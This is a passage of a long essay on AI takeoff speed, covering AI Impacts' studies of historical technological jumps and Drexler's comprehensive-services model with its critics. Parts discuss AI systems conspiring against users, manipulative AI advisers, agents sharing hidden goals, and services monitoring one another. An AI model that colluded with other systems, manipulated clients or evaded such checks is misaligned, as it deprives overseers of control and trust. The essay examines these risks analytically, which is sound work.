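By 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five advances that were each worth more than ten years of earlier progress on a measure people cared about. It therefore considered the base rate of such jumps extremely low. It reviewed eleven arguments that AI would be different and found none convincing, though it called the question open. Christiano also answered some of these arguments, such as the comparison with chimpanzees and the missing insight. Three others bear more directly on how a single project might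 get ahead.

One argument for a sudden jump is that AI is easy to copy. Once a developer had built one AGI, it could run many copies at little extra cost, so the world might go from no AGI to millions almost at once. AI Impacts replied that nearly every product, especially software, is easier to copy than to develop. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying multiplies the new system's advantage over the old one, so it produces a large jump only if the new system is already far better. This reply holds if the slightly worse AI is already in wide use, but it is weaker if developers keep several generations of AI to themselves.

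Another argument for sudden jumps is that machines have uneven skills. A machine cannot replace a person until it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. When self-driving cars become safe enough for every road, they may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts answered that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, which is common, while large discontinuities are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. This doesn't always work. For example, a driver who still has to steer can't use a computer's speed. AI Impacts considered the argument answered unless it had overlooked a pattern of such cases.

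The last of the three concerns thresholds in payoff. Boats may improve gradually, but at some point they become able to reach the next island, and the ability to take over the world might depend on technical progress in the same way. AI Impacts replied with an economic argument. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful when its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than when they travel just under. Manufacturers whose guns reach only 100 metres per second will then pay almost a hundred times the usual cost to cross the threshold. The first guns to cross it will be far better but also far more expensive, so buyers won't see a sudden improvement in value for money.

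This explanation requires manufacturers to know about the threshold in advance. It also explains only why value for money would change smoothly, and value for money is not what matters most in a struggle for power. Someone who pays a hundred times as much for a gun that is a hundred times as useful can still defeat everyone without one.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts needed many more cases to test the base rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes collecting about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and offering rewards. Discover reported that a strong example could earn $50 to $500. The researchers then looked for historical data and chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps. They had not finished with around fifty of the suggestions when they described the method.

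The researchers measured each advance against the trend before it. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, they compared growth factors. If a measure had been doubling every 20 years, an invention that suddenly multiplied it by eight would equal 60 years of progress. They classed discontinuities of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred as large.

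The result depends on the choice of trend. The researchers decided case by case whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, and how far back the current trend went. Many lines fit a short, sparse or noisy record, so a point far above one line may not be surprising. The researchers called a discontinuity "robust" only if one of them judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. A type of explosive flash lamp from 1943 raised light intensity by about 1,000 years' worth of progress but failed this test.

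Some early readers objected to measuring jumps in calendar years, because this makes them much harder to find in fields that are already moving fast. If a technology's performance doubles every year, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 1,000, and a century of progress multiplies it by about 10<sup>30</sup>. Suppose AI capability had been doubling every year and one project then improved its system a thousandfold in a week. That would be a fast takeoff, but AI Impacts would count it as a discontinuity of only about ten years, far below its threshold for a large one.

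### Ten jumps of more than a century

Grace (2020) reported the results that April in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Ten events caused a large and robust discontinuity in at least one of the trends studied. Grace gave the number of trends as both 37 and 38, while AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated at the same time, lists 38 in about 21 areas.

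| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph cable | speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph cable | speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | altitude reached | 227 |
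| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | nuclear weapons | explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | intercontinental ballistic missile | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | a ceramic superconductor | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

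Five other events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the records were too unclear for these departures to be remarkable.

Several of the ten look less impressive on a slightly different measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was around one mile. But the shells were small, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city.

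The Atlantic crossings fit the argument from uneven skills that AI Impacts had rejected in 2018. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster every few years, but they could not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The missile had to cause a jump for a similar reason. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the ocean only by travelling at about 7,000 knots or more, which was far faster than any aeroplane at the time.

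A capable but unreliable AI could follow the same path. It might become faster and more knowledgeable for years before it was dependable enough to work alone, and by then it might far exceed human workers in speed and knowledge. Grace noted that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the missile's jump. People could therefore prepare for this kind of surprise if they knew where the threshold was.

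A sudden jump also need not give anyone a large lead over competitors. Alcock and Brown's non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919 was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for ships, but they were not far ahead of their rivals. A newspaper had offered a large prize for the first such flight, and several other teams were preparing to attempt it that year. AI Impacts measured how far the best example of a technology moved beyond the previous best, whereas a decisive project needs a large lead over the next group.

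### The *Great Eastern*

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry thousands of passengers to the Far East. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* lacked a long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. This was reasonable because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. By an old formula for cargo capacity, the *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, while the navy's largest ship a year later measured 4,116. If tonnage had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend.

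An exponential curve fits the navy's ships badly. Between 1701 and 1867, eleven of them were more than ten years ahead of it, because growth kept speeding up. A hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, fits much better. If *T* is tonnage, then 1/*T*<sup>3</sup> fell in a roughly straight line that would have reached zero in about 1869, 11 years after 1858. The *Great Eastern* was 5.6 times as large as the navy's largest ship, so its 1/*T*<sup>3</sup> was about 174 times smaller. The line falls that low only when one 174th of the 11 years remains, so the hyperbola predicts a ship of that size about three weeks before it reaches infinity. This makes the *Great Eastern* about 11 years early, compared with 416 years on the exponential curve. Measured by weight instead of tonnage, the jump shrinks from 407 years to 13.

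This curve reaches infinite ship size in 1869, so it is unsurprising that the jump disappears, because no ship launched in 1858, however large, could have been more than about 11 years early. The curve also stopped fitting the data almost immediately, as no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage until 1901.

An intelligence explosion can have the same shape. In Christiano's example, the speed of research doubles in less and less time, and someone who fitted a hyperbola to that record would find no discontinuity. A finding that technologies rarely jump would therefore not rule out the last stage of AI progress feeling sudden to everyone involved.

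Nuño Sempere, who studied the ship independently in *Discontinuous Progress*, put the jump at only about 40 years. He compared ships by length, and the *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as earlier ones. No one built a longer ship for 41 years. That figure is more relevant to a rival because it shows how long the ship stayed ahead. But the lead had little commercial value. The ship's first American venture brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected, and the owners sold it after years of losses. Other shipbuilders may have had no reason to catch up.

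### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a much more serious example, because they changed the balance of power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates explosives by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of each. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had improved from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500, even counting the weight of its casing. That equals about 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend, and over 3,000 years on the other trends the researchers tried.

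On the available figures, however, the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper per unit of explosive power than conventional explosives. An early bomb cost about $25 million to make, or $335 million in 2014 dollars, and had the power of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to about $16,800 per ton. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946 averaged about $111,000 per ton. TNT itself cost about $10,400 per ton at 1920 prices, again in 2014 dollars, and the same power from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. The comparison is rough, because the figures for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, which may be a small part of a bomb's cost. AI Impacts also had no long record of prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in cost.

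Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considered two reasons why progress might be smoother on measures like cost. The first is that if projects become a little cheaper every year, people will start each one as soon as it is worthwhile, so none will suddenly become a great bargain. This doesn't fit nuclear weapons, because a few years before 1945 even physicists generally thought they were impossible, so nobody was waiting for them to become cheap enough to build. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* says they were "just discovered after it was cost-effective to build them". The second reason is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. Grace thought the nuclear case gave this some support.

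But other things about the bomb mattered more than its cost per ton. One aircraft could now destroy as much as a large fleet, and Grace pointed out that aircraft and crews seemed to cost much more than the bombs they carried. The jump may therefore have been larger in the full cost of destroying a city than in the price of the explosive. The bomb also gave the United States a four-year monopoly, which it would have had at almost any price per ton. A government that wants a decisive advantage will accept poor value for money, so smooth progress in cost-effectiveness gives its rivals little protection.

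### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large and robust discontinuity. An average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of one in any given year, but these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress because each one was so large. For example, if a measure rises by one unit a year for 900 years and then by 150 units in a single year, that one jump supplies 150 of the 1,050 units, or about 14 percent.

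At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a large jump in AI at some point in the next 30 years is about 3 percent. But people who worry about a decisive project mostly want to know whether AI will pass a particular level, such as the ability to overpower its rivals, during a jump. The 14 percent figure, or about one in seven, is a better guide to that. This chance is low but not negligible for an event that could decide the future.

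Neither figure is an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts called its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends contain jumps. Even this bound could be too low, because the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

A sample chosen this way should make jumps look too common. Even so, Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. Later the group received better suggestions and also found jumps without looking for them, so she decided that the early searches had not been very effective. The biased sample can't show how common jumps are, but it was enough to correct an expectation that a search would find almost nothing. The group had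 about five verified cases of more than ten years in 2018 and 15 robust ones by 2020.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in speed. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace described the overall pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, an AI project that made a sudden advance would often be entering a period of faster progress, in which even a short delay would leave rivals further behind. But those rivals would also have many easy improvements to copy or discover.

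Christiano's best support came from which kinds of measures jumped. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature that was not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including weaker ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends came close to measuring what a product was for, and none of them contained a large discontinuity. Christiano's answer about chimpanzees would predict this, since he expected smooth progress in whatever people are trying hard to improve. But six trends are very few, and Grace left open whether more effort makes progress smoother. Developers are also not trying to improve abilities such as deceiving an operator, so these are more like the sixteen features that averaged more discontinuities.

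### Sudden doublings of the world economy

Christiano's doubling test for a slow takeoff also applies to the past and to any timescale. A doubling of world output in *n* years should follow an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo checked estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, although it had probably never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. At the rate of growth just before that period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

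The Industrial Revolution changed the world more quickly than farming did, but it looks like a slow takeoff because its fastest doublings of world output followed slower ones that were already fast by earlier standards. Farming, the other great acceleration in these records, looks like a fast takeoff. It would be a precedent for one, but estimates of world output for that period are little more than guesses.

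### Jumps in AI benchmarks

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a substantial discontinuity. Chess programs' ratings rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognizing images in 2012 helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but the researchers had just two earlier years of results to compare it with.

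Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in 2025, when much more evidence was available. Its safety plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. The paper cites Grace's study as evidence that large jumps are rare, and also explains why they should be. Progress in a heavily funded field comes from work on many separate problems. If a system needs all of them solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If different solutions can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel out.

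The benchmark results mostly fit this. Owen found in 2024 that scores on broad collections of tasks were predictable to within 20 percentage points when training compute grew tenfold. Individual tasks were less predictable, but even where researchers had reported sudden gains, most were no larger than 50 points. The DeepMind team found only a few cases of a model's accuracy rising from chance level to more than 90 percent. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and another GPT-4 on a test designed to mislead language models. Each followed an increase in training compute of roughly tenfold or more.

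Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each part improves gradually, from 70 to 90 to 99 percent, its score jumps from 3 to 35 to 90 percent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns against taking too much comfort from this, because users usually need the whole answer to be right, and researchers may identify the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them.

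*Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues that smooth benchmarks might also reflect how researchers work. A reply in the discussion adds that a technology's first few innovations tend to be jumpier than later ones. Early aeroplanes improved in leaps, while airliners now improve modestly from year to year. The smooth record of existing AI is therefore much more relevant to AGI if AGI grows out of today's language models than if it is a new technology.

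Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for changes in the speed of progress instead of single jumps. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The later rate was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it produced a false positive 38 percent of the time on average.

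Even if the acceleration was real, it was small by AI Impacts' standards, and nothing in this record is a jump like the telegraph or the atomic bomb. After a year at the faster pace, the best models would be about one year ahead of the old trend, and they would need more than ten years to get ten years ahead.

But DeepMind assumes only that progress will be continuous relative to computing power, data and research effort. AI could still improve very suddenly in calendar time if those inputs grew suddenly. According to the paper, there is a significant chance of this once AI matches expert researchers in machine learning, because automated research would multiply the effort going into the next system. A developer that automated its research first could therefore get far ahead of its rivals within months, even if its progress remained continuous relative to those inputs.

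## January 2019: Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many services

In 2018, people who wrote about an intelligence explosion usually imagined one AI system rewriting itself. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought AI could speed up AI research without such a system, by taking over researchers' work one task at a time. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collects forty short chapters that he had been circulating as separate documents since December 2016. He wrote them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and several of them answer Bostrom's book directly.

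Drexler called his model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In this model, general capability comes from a large collection of AI systems that each do some task for a client, and some of them build new services. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. The collection as a whole could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but no single part would need goals for the world at large.

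In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, compared it to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Ngo recalled that Drexler had promoted nanotechnology as a precise form of manufacturing rather than as a swarm of machines that copy themselves. CAIS similarly keeps recursive improvement but drops the self-improving machine. The older case for a decisive project assumed that somebody would build this machine first, but if Drexler was right, it might never be worth building.

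### Research that speeds itself up

Drexler's standard example of a service was translation. A translation system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and stops. Developing the system is a separate job, in which someone gathers texts, chooses a design for the neural network, trains it, tests it and releases a fixed version. By 2017, programs were already doing parts of this job. Some searched for better network designs or training algorithms, and Drexler thought they had overtaken human designers in that narrow area. When a senior person at DeepMind told him that choosing the settings for a training run would require human judgement, he asked, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" A DeepMind paper then described a program that chose those settings better than people did.

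A better training algorithm improves the next translation system and also the next program that searches for training algorithms. Each round of research makes the following round faster, even though no program modifies itself. Drexler saw little reason to put the tools of an AI developer inside a translation system. A central developer can collect experience from every copy in use, as makers of self-driving cars do with millions of miles of driving a day, and then upgrade them all. A system that learned only from its own experience would have much less data.

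Drexler's general argument is that if AI keeps advancing, it will gradually become able to do and speed up every task that people do. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that computers can't yet do, so AI will gradually speed up all of AI research. Drexler expected people to keep supplying the basic insights for some time, while AI took less and less time to turn each insight into a working system.

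The model allows for a fast takeoff. Drexler thought that automated research could move at a pace with no obvious limit, and he warned that risks might arrive sooner than people expected. But he agreed with Christiano about the order of events. An AI that could improve AI designs would be useful for ordinary research before it could plan a takeover, and its developers would use it that way as soon as they could. By the time anyone could build a superintelligent agent, the world should already have very powerful AI services.

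### Broad knowledge and narrow tasks

A perfect translation system would need broad knowledge of the world. Understanding chemistry helps in translating a chemistry textbook well, and translating a novel requires some understanding of why people behave as they do. Drexler thought such a system could have superhuman knowledge and still be harmless, because it would use that knowledge only to translate text.

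This conflicts with Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument, which holds that whatever an AI's final goal is, it will probably be better able to achieve it if it gathers resources, protects itself and becomes more intelligent. Drexler replied with another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. A highly intelligent system can therefore have a goal that it completes in two seconds with a fixed amount of computing power, such as translating a sentence. Gathering resources or preventing a shutdown next week would not help it do that.

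Drexler also thought that stronger optimization would make such systems safer. If developers reward a translation system for quality and penalize it for using computing time, every calculation about something other than translation counts against it. A well-optimized component, he wrote, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But the principle, as Drexler states it, covers only tasks that both use substantial resources and are irrelevant to the developers' objectives. An unwanted habit that uses almost no resources could survive, and so could one that improves the system's score, such as giving a pleasing answer instead of an accurate one.

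Translation is also an easy case, because the task is over when the text is finished. Engineering design is harder, because a system that designs spacecraft has to model the physical world, make plans and explain them to people, and these are the abilities that worried Bostrom. Drexler divided the job among several components. One discusses with the customer what to build, and another turns the result into a technical specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them. People compare the best designs and decide which to build. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler thought human involvement would be little hindrance here, since finding out what the customer wants is part of designing anything.

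Drexler expected that a world with advanced AI would still have agents. He was willing to call a self-driving car an agent because it plans and acts, and he thought people would want many such systems. He objected to agents whose goals have no limit in time or scope.

### What a unified agent would add

Suppose a hospital needs a system that translates doctors' notes for patients who speak another language. In a mature version of CAIS, the hospital would describe the problem to a service that interprets requests. Other services would propose designs, predict what patients and doctors might object to, build the system, look for dangerous mistakes and monitor it in use. A single AGI agent could also do all this, but it would need the same abilities. Drexler argued that combining them in one agent would not make them simpler and would make them harder to inspect.

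Separate services can also check one another. If five critics each have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing that a proposed design is deceptive, the chance that at least one notices is about 83 percent. Writers on AI risk had objected that superintelligent systems would conspire against their users. Drexler answered that conspiracies are fragile when they need many members, when a single defector can expose them, and when the members have different training, different information and no memory of earlier rounds. Developers could arrange all these conditions, and would often want them anyway to improve quality.

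Drexler applied similar reasoning to advice. Suppose an AI adviser has a plan worth 100 to the client, who will follow it with a probability of 50 percent if the adviser describes it honestly. It also has a plan worth 80, which it can make attractive enough that the client will follow it with a probability of 90 percent. If developers reward the adviser for results, the worse plan scores 72 on average and the better one 50, so training encourages manipulation. If they reward it for how well a plan would work once the client had chosen it, the better plan scores 100 and the worse one 80, and the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. Drexler acknowledged that competition could undo this, because the most manipulative advisers may attract the most users.

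Drexler concluded that there was no compelling reason to build a self-improving agent with open-ended goals, but this was partly a recommendation. He thought someone would probably build AGI agents anyway unless others actively prevented it, because many people wanted to and powerful services would make it easier.

### Capability and power over others

In the chapters on strategy, Drexler applied his model to the question of a decisive project. Bostrom had listed several "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, including hacking, strategic planning and technological research. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so no two agents can have the same one at once. Drexler proposed the word "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. Twenty countries could all have the same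 supercapability, such as AI that finds software flaws better than any human expert, without any of them having the hacking superpower.

Drexler expected the ability to do AI research to be spread widely. In 2019 many independent groups were developing a growing variety of AI tools and applications, and he found it hard to imagine that one system would contain more AI capability than the rest of the world. Any design capable enough to be dangerous would exist in many copies, trained on different data for different purposes, and people could use some of them to monitor the others.

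He used this to argue that superintelligent agents need not threaten the world, even if nobody had worked out how to give them good goals. If equally intelligent AI services came first, people could use them to prepare for an unfriendly superintelligence. AI systems would simulate contests between attackers and defenders, deliberately favouring the attackers. Governments or others would then build the defences that had won by a wide margin, and give them far more resources than any attacker was likely to have. They would also watch for physical capabilities that could become threatening, and intervene before anyone could use them.

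Drexler also criticized the plan of building a well-meaning superintelligence and letting it take control. He thought no one could define human values in a way people would generally accept, or build a system they would trust to optimize the world. He also thought an attempt to take control, open or secret, would probably provoke powerful states into acting first. Hanson had raised this last point against Yudkowsky in 2008. Drexler's new claim was that a decisive project was unnecessary, because defensive services could provide physical security.

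To be reliable, the defences in this alternative would have to cover everyone who might build something dangerous and be strong enough to stop any of them. A world with such a system would come close to having a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If one country deployed the defences alone, other countries would have reason to see the deployment as a decisive project. Countries deploying them together would first have to agree on who watches whom. Drexler wrote that his sketch raised more questions than it could explore, including how the interests of powerful actors might come to match well enough.

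Another difficulty is that the services that make defence possible also make it easier to build a dangerous agent, so a reckless developer might build one before the defences are ready. The premise that some rivals will be careless therefore still holds in Drexler's model, but he replaced the claim that one project must stop them with the hope that a well-prepared world could contain them.

### Two passages that complicate the picture

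Drexler's model is compatible with one project getting far ahead. He wrote that applying AI to AI research could open a large gap between the leader and the runner-up, and that strong advantages in tasks such as hacking, economic production or strategic planning could then be decisive.

In another chapter, Drexler argued that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralization. Private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources would probably matter more as automation advanced. If progress accelerated steeply and depended on tools that the leader did not share, the best capabilities might end up in a single organization, even though the work would still consist of many separate tasks. A company could be a decisive project with thousands of specialized services and no self-improving agent.

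CAIS is mainly a claim about how AI systems are organized, which is separate from how power is distributed among their owners. A balance between owners could break for reasons unrelated to agents. If the United States discovered how to run neural networks far more efficiently and kept the hardware secret, its services would improve faster than anyone else's, and stealing the software would not help a rival without the machines to run it.

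Even a balance between equal powers might not be stable. If AI advisers on every side predicted that whoever attacked first would certainly win, each side would have a reason to attack before the others. In a milder case, a second power could still defeat the attacker, but only by taking control of most of the world for a while itself. Drexler would have to reply that defence can be made stronger than attack, and he gave some grounds for this, such as existing operating systems with mathematical proofs of important security properties. But he did not show that defence would win in general, and attack may have the advantage with biological weapons, which Sotala gave as an example.

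### Would agents outcompete services?

Ngo accepted much of the model. He was sympathetic to the idea that AI services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. A system might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as people do. But he doubted that services would remain competitive as AI grew stronger. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

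Ngo's main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his criticism of Drexler, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and general knowledge and changed as he wrote. It is hard to say which service would hold that impression or how it would pass it to a service that writes essays. Ngo allowed that an AGI might have parts, but he thought parts whose roles the system had learned for itself would outperform parts with roles people could understand, as had already happened in much of machine learning.

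He added that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. A translator, a lawyer and an engineer all must understand language and other people's intentions. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to train them once in a single system, especially if that system can pick up new tasks quickly. Such a system would look much like the AGI that Drexler hoped to make unnecessary.

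Drexler replied, in effect, that sharing knowledge does not require sharing goals. He expected translation systems to use overlapping knowledge of chemistry, history and mathematics, without clear borders between them. He was also willing to assume that general learning algorithms would exist. During his talk, someone asked whether a system with both general learning ability and universal competence would be more useful than a system with only one of them. He answered that nobody could say what single goal to use in training a system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis. These were separate tasks, and a general learning algorithm could produce a separate system for each.

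A second group of objections concerns whether people would stay in charge. Ngo argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on how other AI systems carry it out. The services would then merge into one decision-making system, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

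Drexler nevertheless thought there was little pressure to hand the most important decisions to AI. He expected AI to take control of actions where speed matters, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But strategy usually unfolds more slowly, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people a list of excellent options. American nuclear strategy, for example, took years to plan, although it provides for a response within minutes. People at the top can therefore take their time choosing a strategy and let machines carry out the urgent parts. They are also unlikely to give up authority willingly.

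This is plausible for a president, but less so for an investor who only wants more money and doesn't care how an AI earns it. For that investor, an agent that needs no supervision has an obvious value that a set of services lacks. Drexler said that systems built to maximize money would present particularly difficult problems. How much delay matters also varies. If people have to approve each stage of a cancer research programme, a cure might arrive hours or months later. Most people would probably accept that delay in exchange for safety, but a country losing a war might not accept a similar one.

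Drexler argued that people could set the aims of automated AI research and monitor it for danger without slowing it down, as they would if they took part in it. New training algorithms have no effect on the outside world until somebody uses them in an application, so the research could run at full speed while people supervised from outside. This argument depends on the research system itself being safe. A misaligned system could cause harm through the designs it produced, and supervisors would have to recognize the problem in results that arrived faster than they could study them.

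Finally, Ngo argued that technical researchers should keep working mainly on agents, though he was less sure of this than of his other claims. He thought unified agents would eventually overtake services because they would have a more efficient structure and try harder to improve themselves, and because the world was unlikely to agree never to build them. He also thought services were much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If agents carry a 50 percent risk and services a 5 percent risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by cutting the risk from services by nine tenths. He found CAIS most useful as a research programme and as a model of the early steps toward AGI.

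### General models and the economics of services

Within about a month of Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model that could attempt many tasks without separate training for each. Developers train later models of this kind, known as foundation models, on a huge and varied body of data, then adapt them to particular jobs at a small fraction of the original cost. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, argued that the report's main gap was its omission of foundation models. He had taken Drexler to mean that companies would train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation would spread slowly through the economy, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this.

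His example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task. Automating a hundred tasks then costs $100 trillion, and companies will do it gradually, beginning with the most profitable. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Companies will then have automated nothing after spending $998 billion, but all hundred tasks by the time they have spent about $1.1 trillion.

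Barnett expected a more gradual change, because generality comes in degrees. Each new GPT model had been somewhat more general than the last, and he expected this to continue. But he guessed that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating almost everything would take only five to ten orders of magnitude more training compute. If it took five, a factor of 100,000, he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Whether takeoff is fast also depends on how quickly developers can scale up. At a factor of ten a year, five orders of magnitude would take five years, which could still leave time for world output to double over four years first.

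Training the best foundation model is so expensive that only a few firms can afford it, and Barnett thought a firm that fell two orders of magnitude behind the leader in compute would have practically no customers. Different AI systems may still do different jobs, because a small specialized model is cheaper to run than a large general one. A company can use a fairly cheap model to translate text even if it wants the most general one available to do a chief executive's work. But both models might come from the same developer. Such concentration fits Drexler's chapter on centralization much better than his prediction that research capacity would be widely spread.

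A common origin also weakens his argument about conspiracies. If the five critics are versions of one model and share its blind spots, their combined chance of noticing a deception may be little better than 30 percent. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* proposed having models from different companies check each other's work and clearing their memory after each small task. This would restore some of the diversity Drexler was counting on, if rival companies still had models of similar quality. Barnett thought the problem was partly offset because a government can supervise a few large developers more easily than thousands of small ones.

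### One agent or many?

Barnett still credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A critic in the same discussion thought Drexler had this backwards, because the copies of ChatGPT were identical, received the same updates and had nearly the same values. The critic said Yudkowsky had always assumed that a superintelligence would run many copies of itself. In the critic's view, such copies would have no more reason to conflict with each other than the parts of one mind. The critic also said that three large laboratories with three large models looked nothing like an economy of separate tools.

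Barnett agreed that the shared origin counted against Drexler. But he pointed out that GPT-4 responded to requests and did not coordinate with its copies to pursue a long-term plan, and that its values varied somewhat with its instructions. A general worker can still hold a specialized job, as human assistants do, so general models could still produce a varied economy of services. The critic expected future models to act more independently and to have goals shaped more by their training and less by instructions, and suggested that the two make bets and revisit the question in two years.

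Since then, developers have made general models into agents that work for long periods, sometimes in large teams. These teams are organized much as Drexler described. One agent divides up a project, others do the parts, and others check the results, each with a bounded assignment. But the members are often copies of one general model, so much of Ngo's prediction about shared abilities also came true. By 2023, Drexler had already conceded that language models made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that this weakened his claim that a unified agent would be too complicated. He still saw no persuasive argument that such agents were more valuable or safer than a well-organized group of specialized ones.

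How a team is organized doesn't settle whether it would behave as one agent. The members might share a hidden goal learned in training and help each other pursue it, or their separate instructions and information might keep them from acting together. Researchers can at least test Drexler's conditions for preventing conspiracies by varying the number of agents, their memory and their origins, and measuring how often one reports another.

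Drexler's wider forecasting record is not reassuring. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that seven futurists made thirty-year predictions in 1995, and that Drexler did worst. He expected that by 2026 people would have nanotechnological assemblers and uploaded minds, and would be able to revive the cryonically frozen. The commenter credits him with predicting, in 1986, a global hypertext system. His failed predictions concerned technologies that barely existed, whereas in 2019 he was extending what AI developers already did. He was right that they would automate their own research piece by piece, and this part of his model does not depend on whether the tools are general or specialized.

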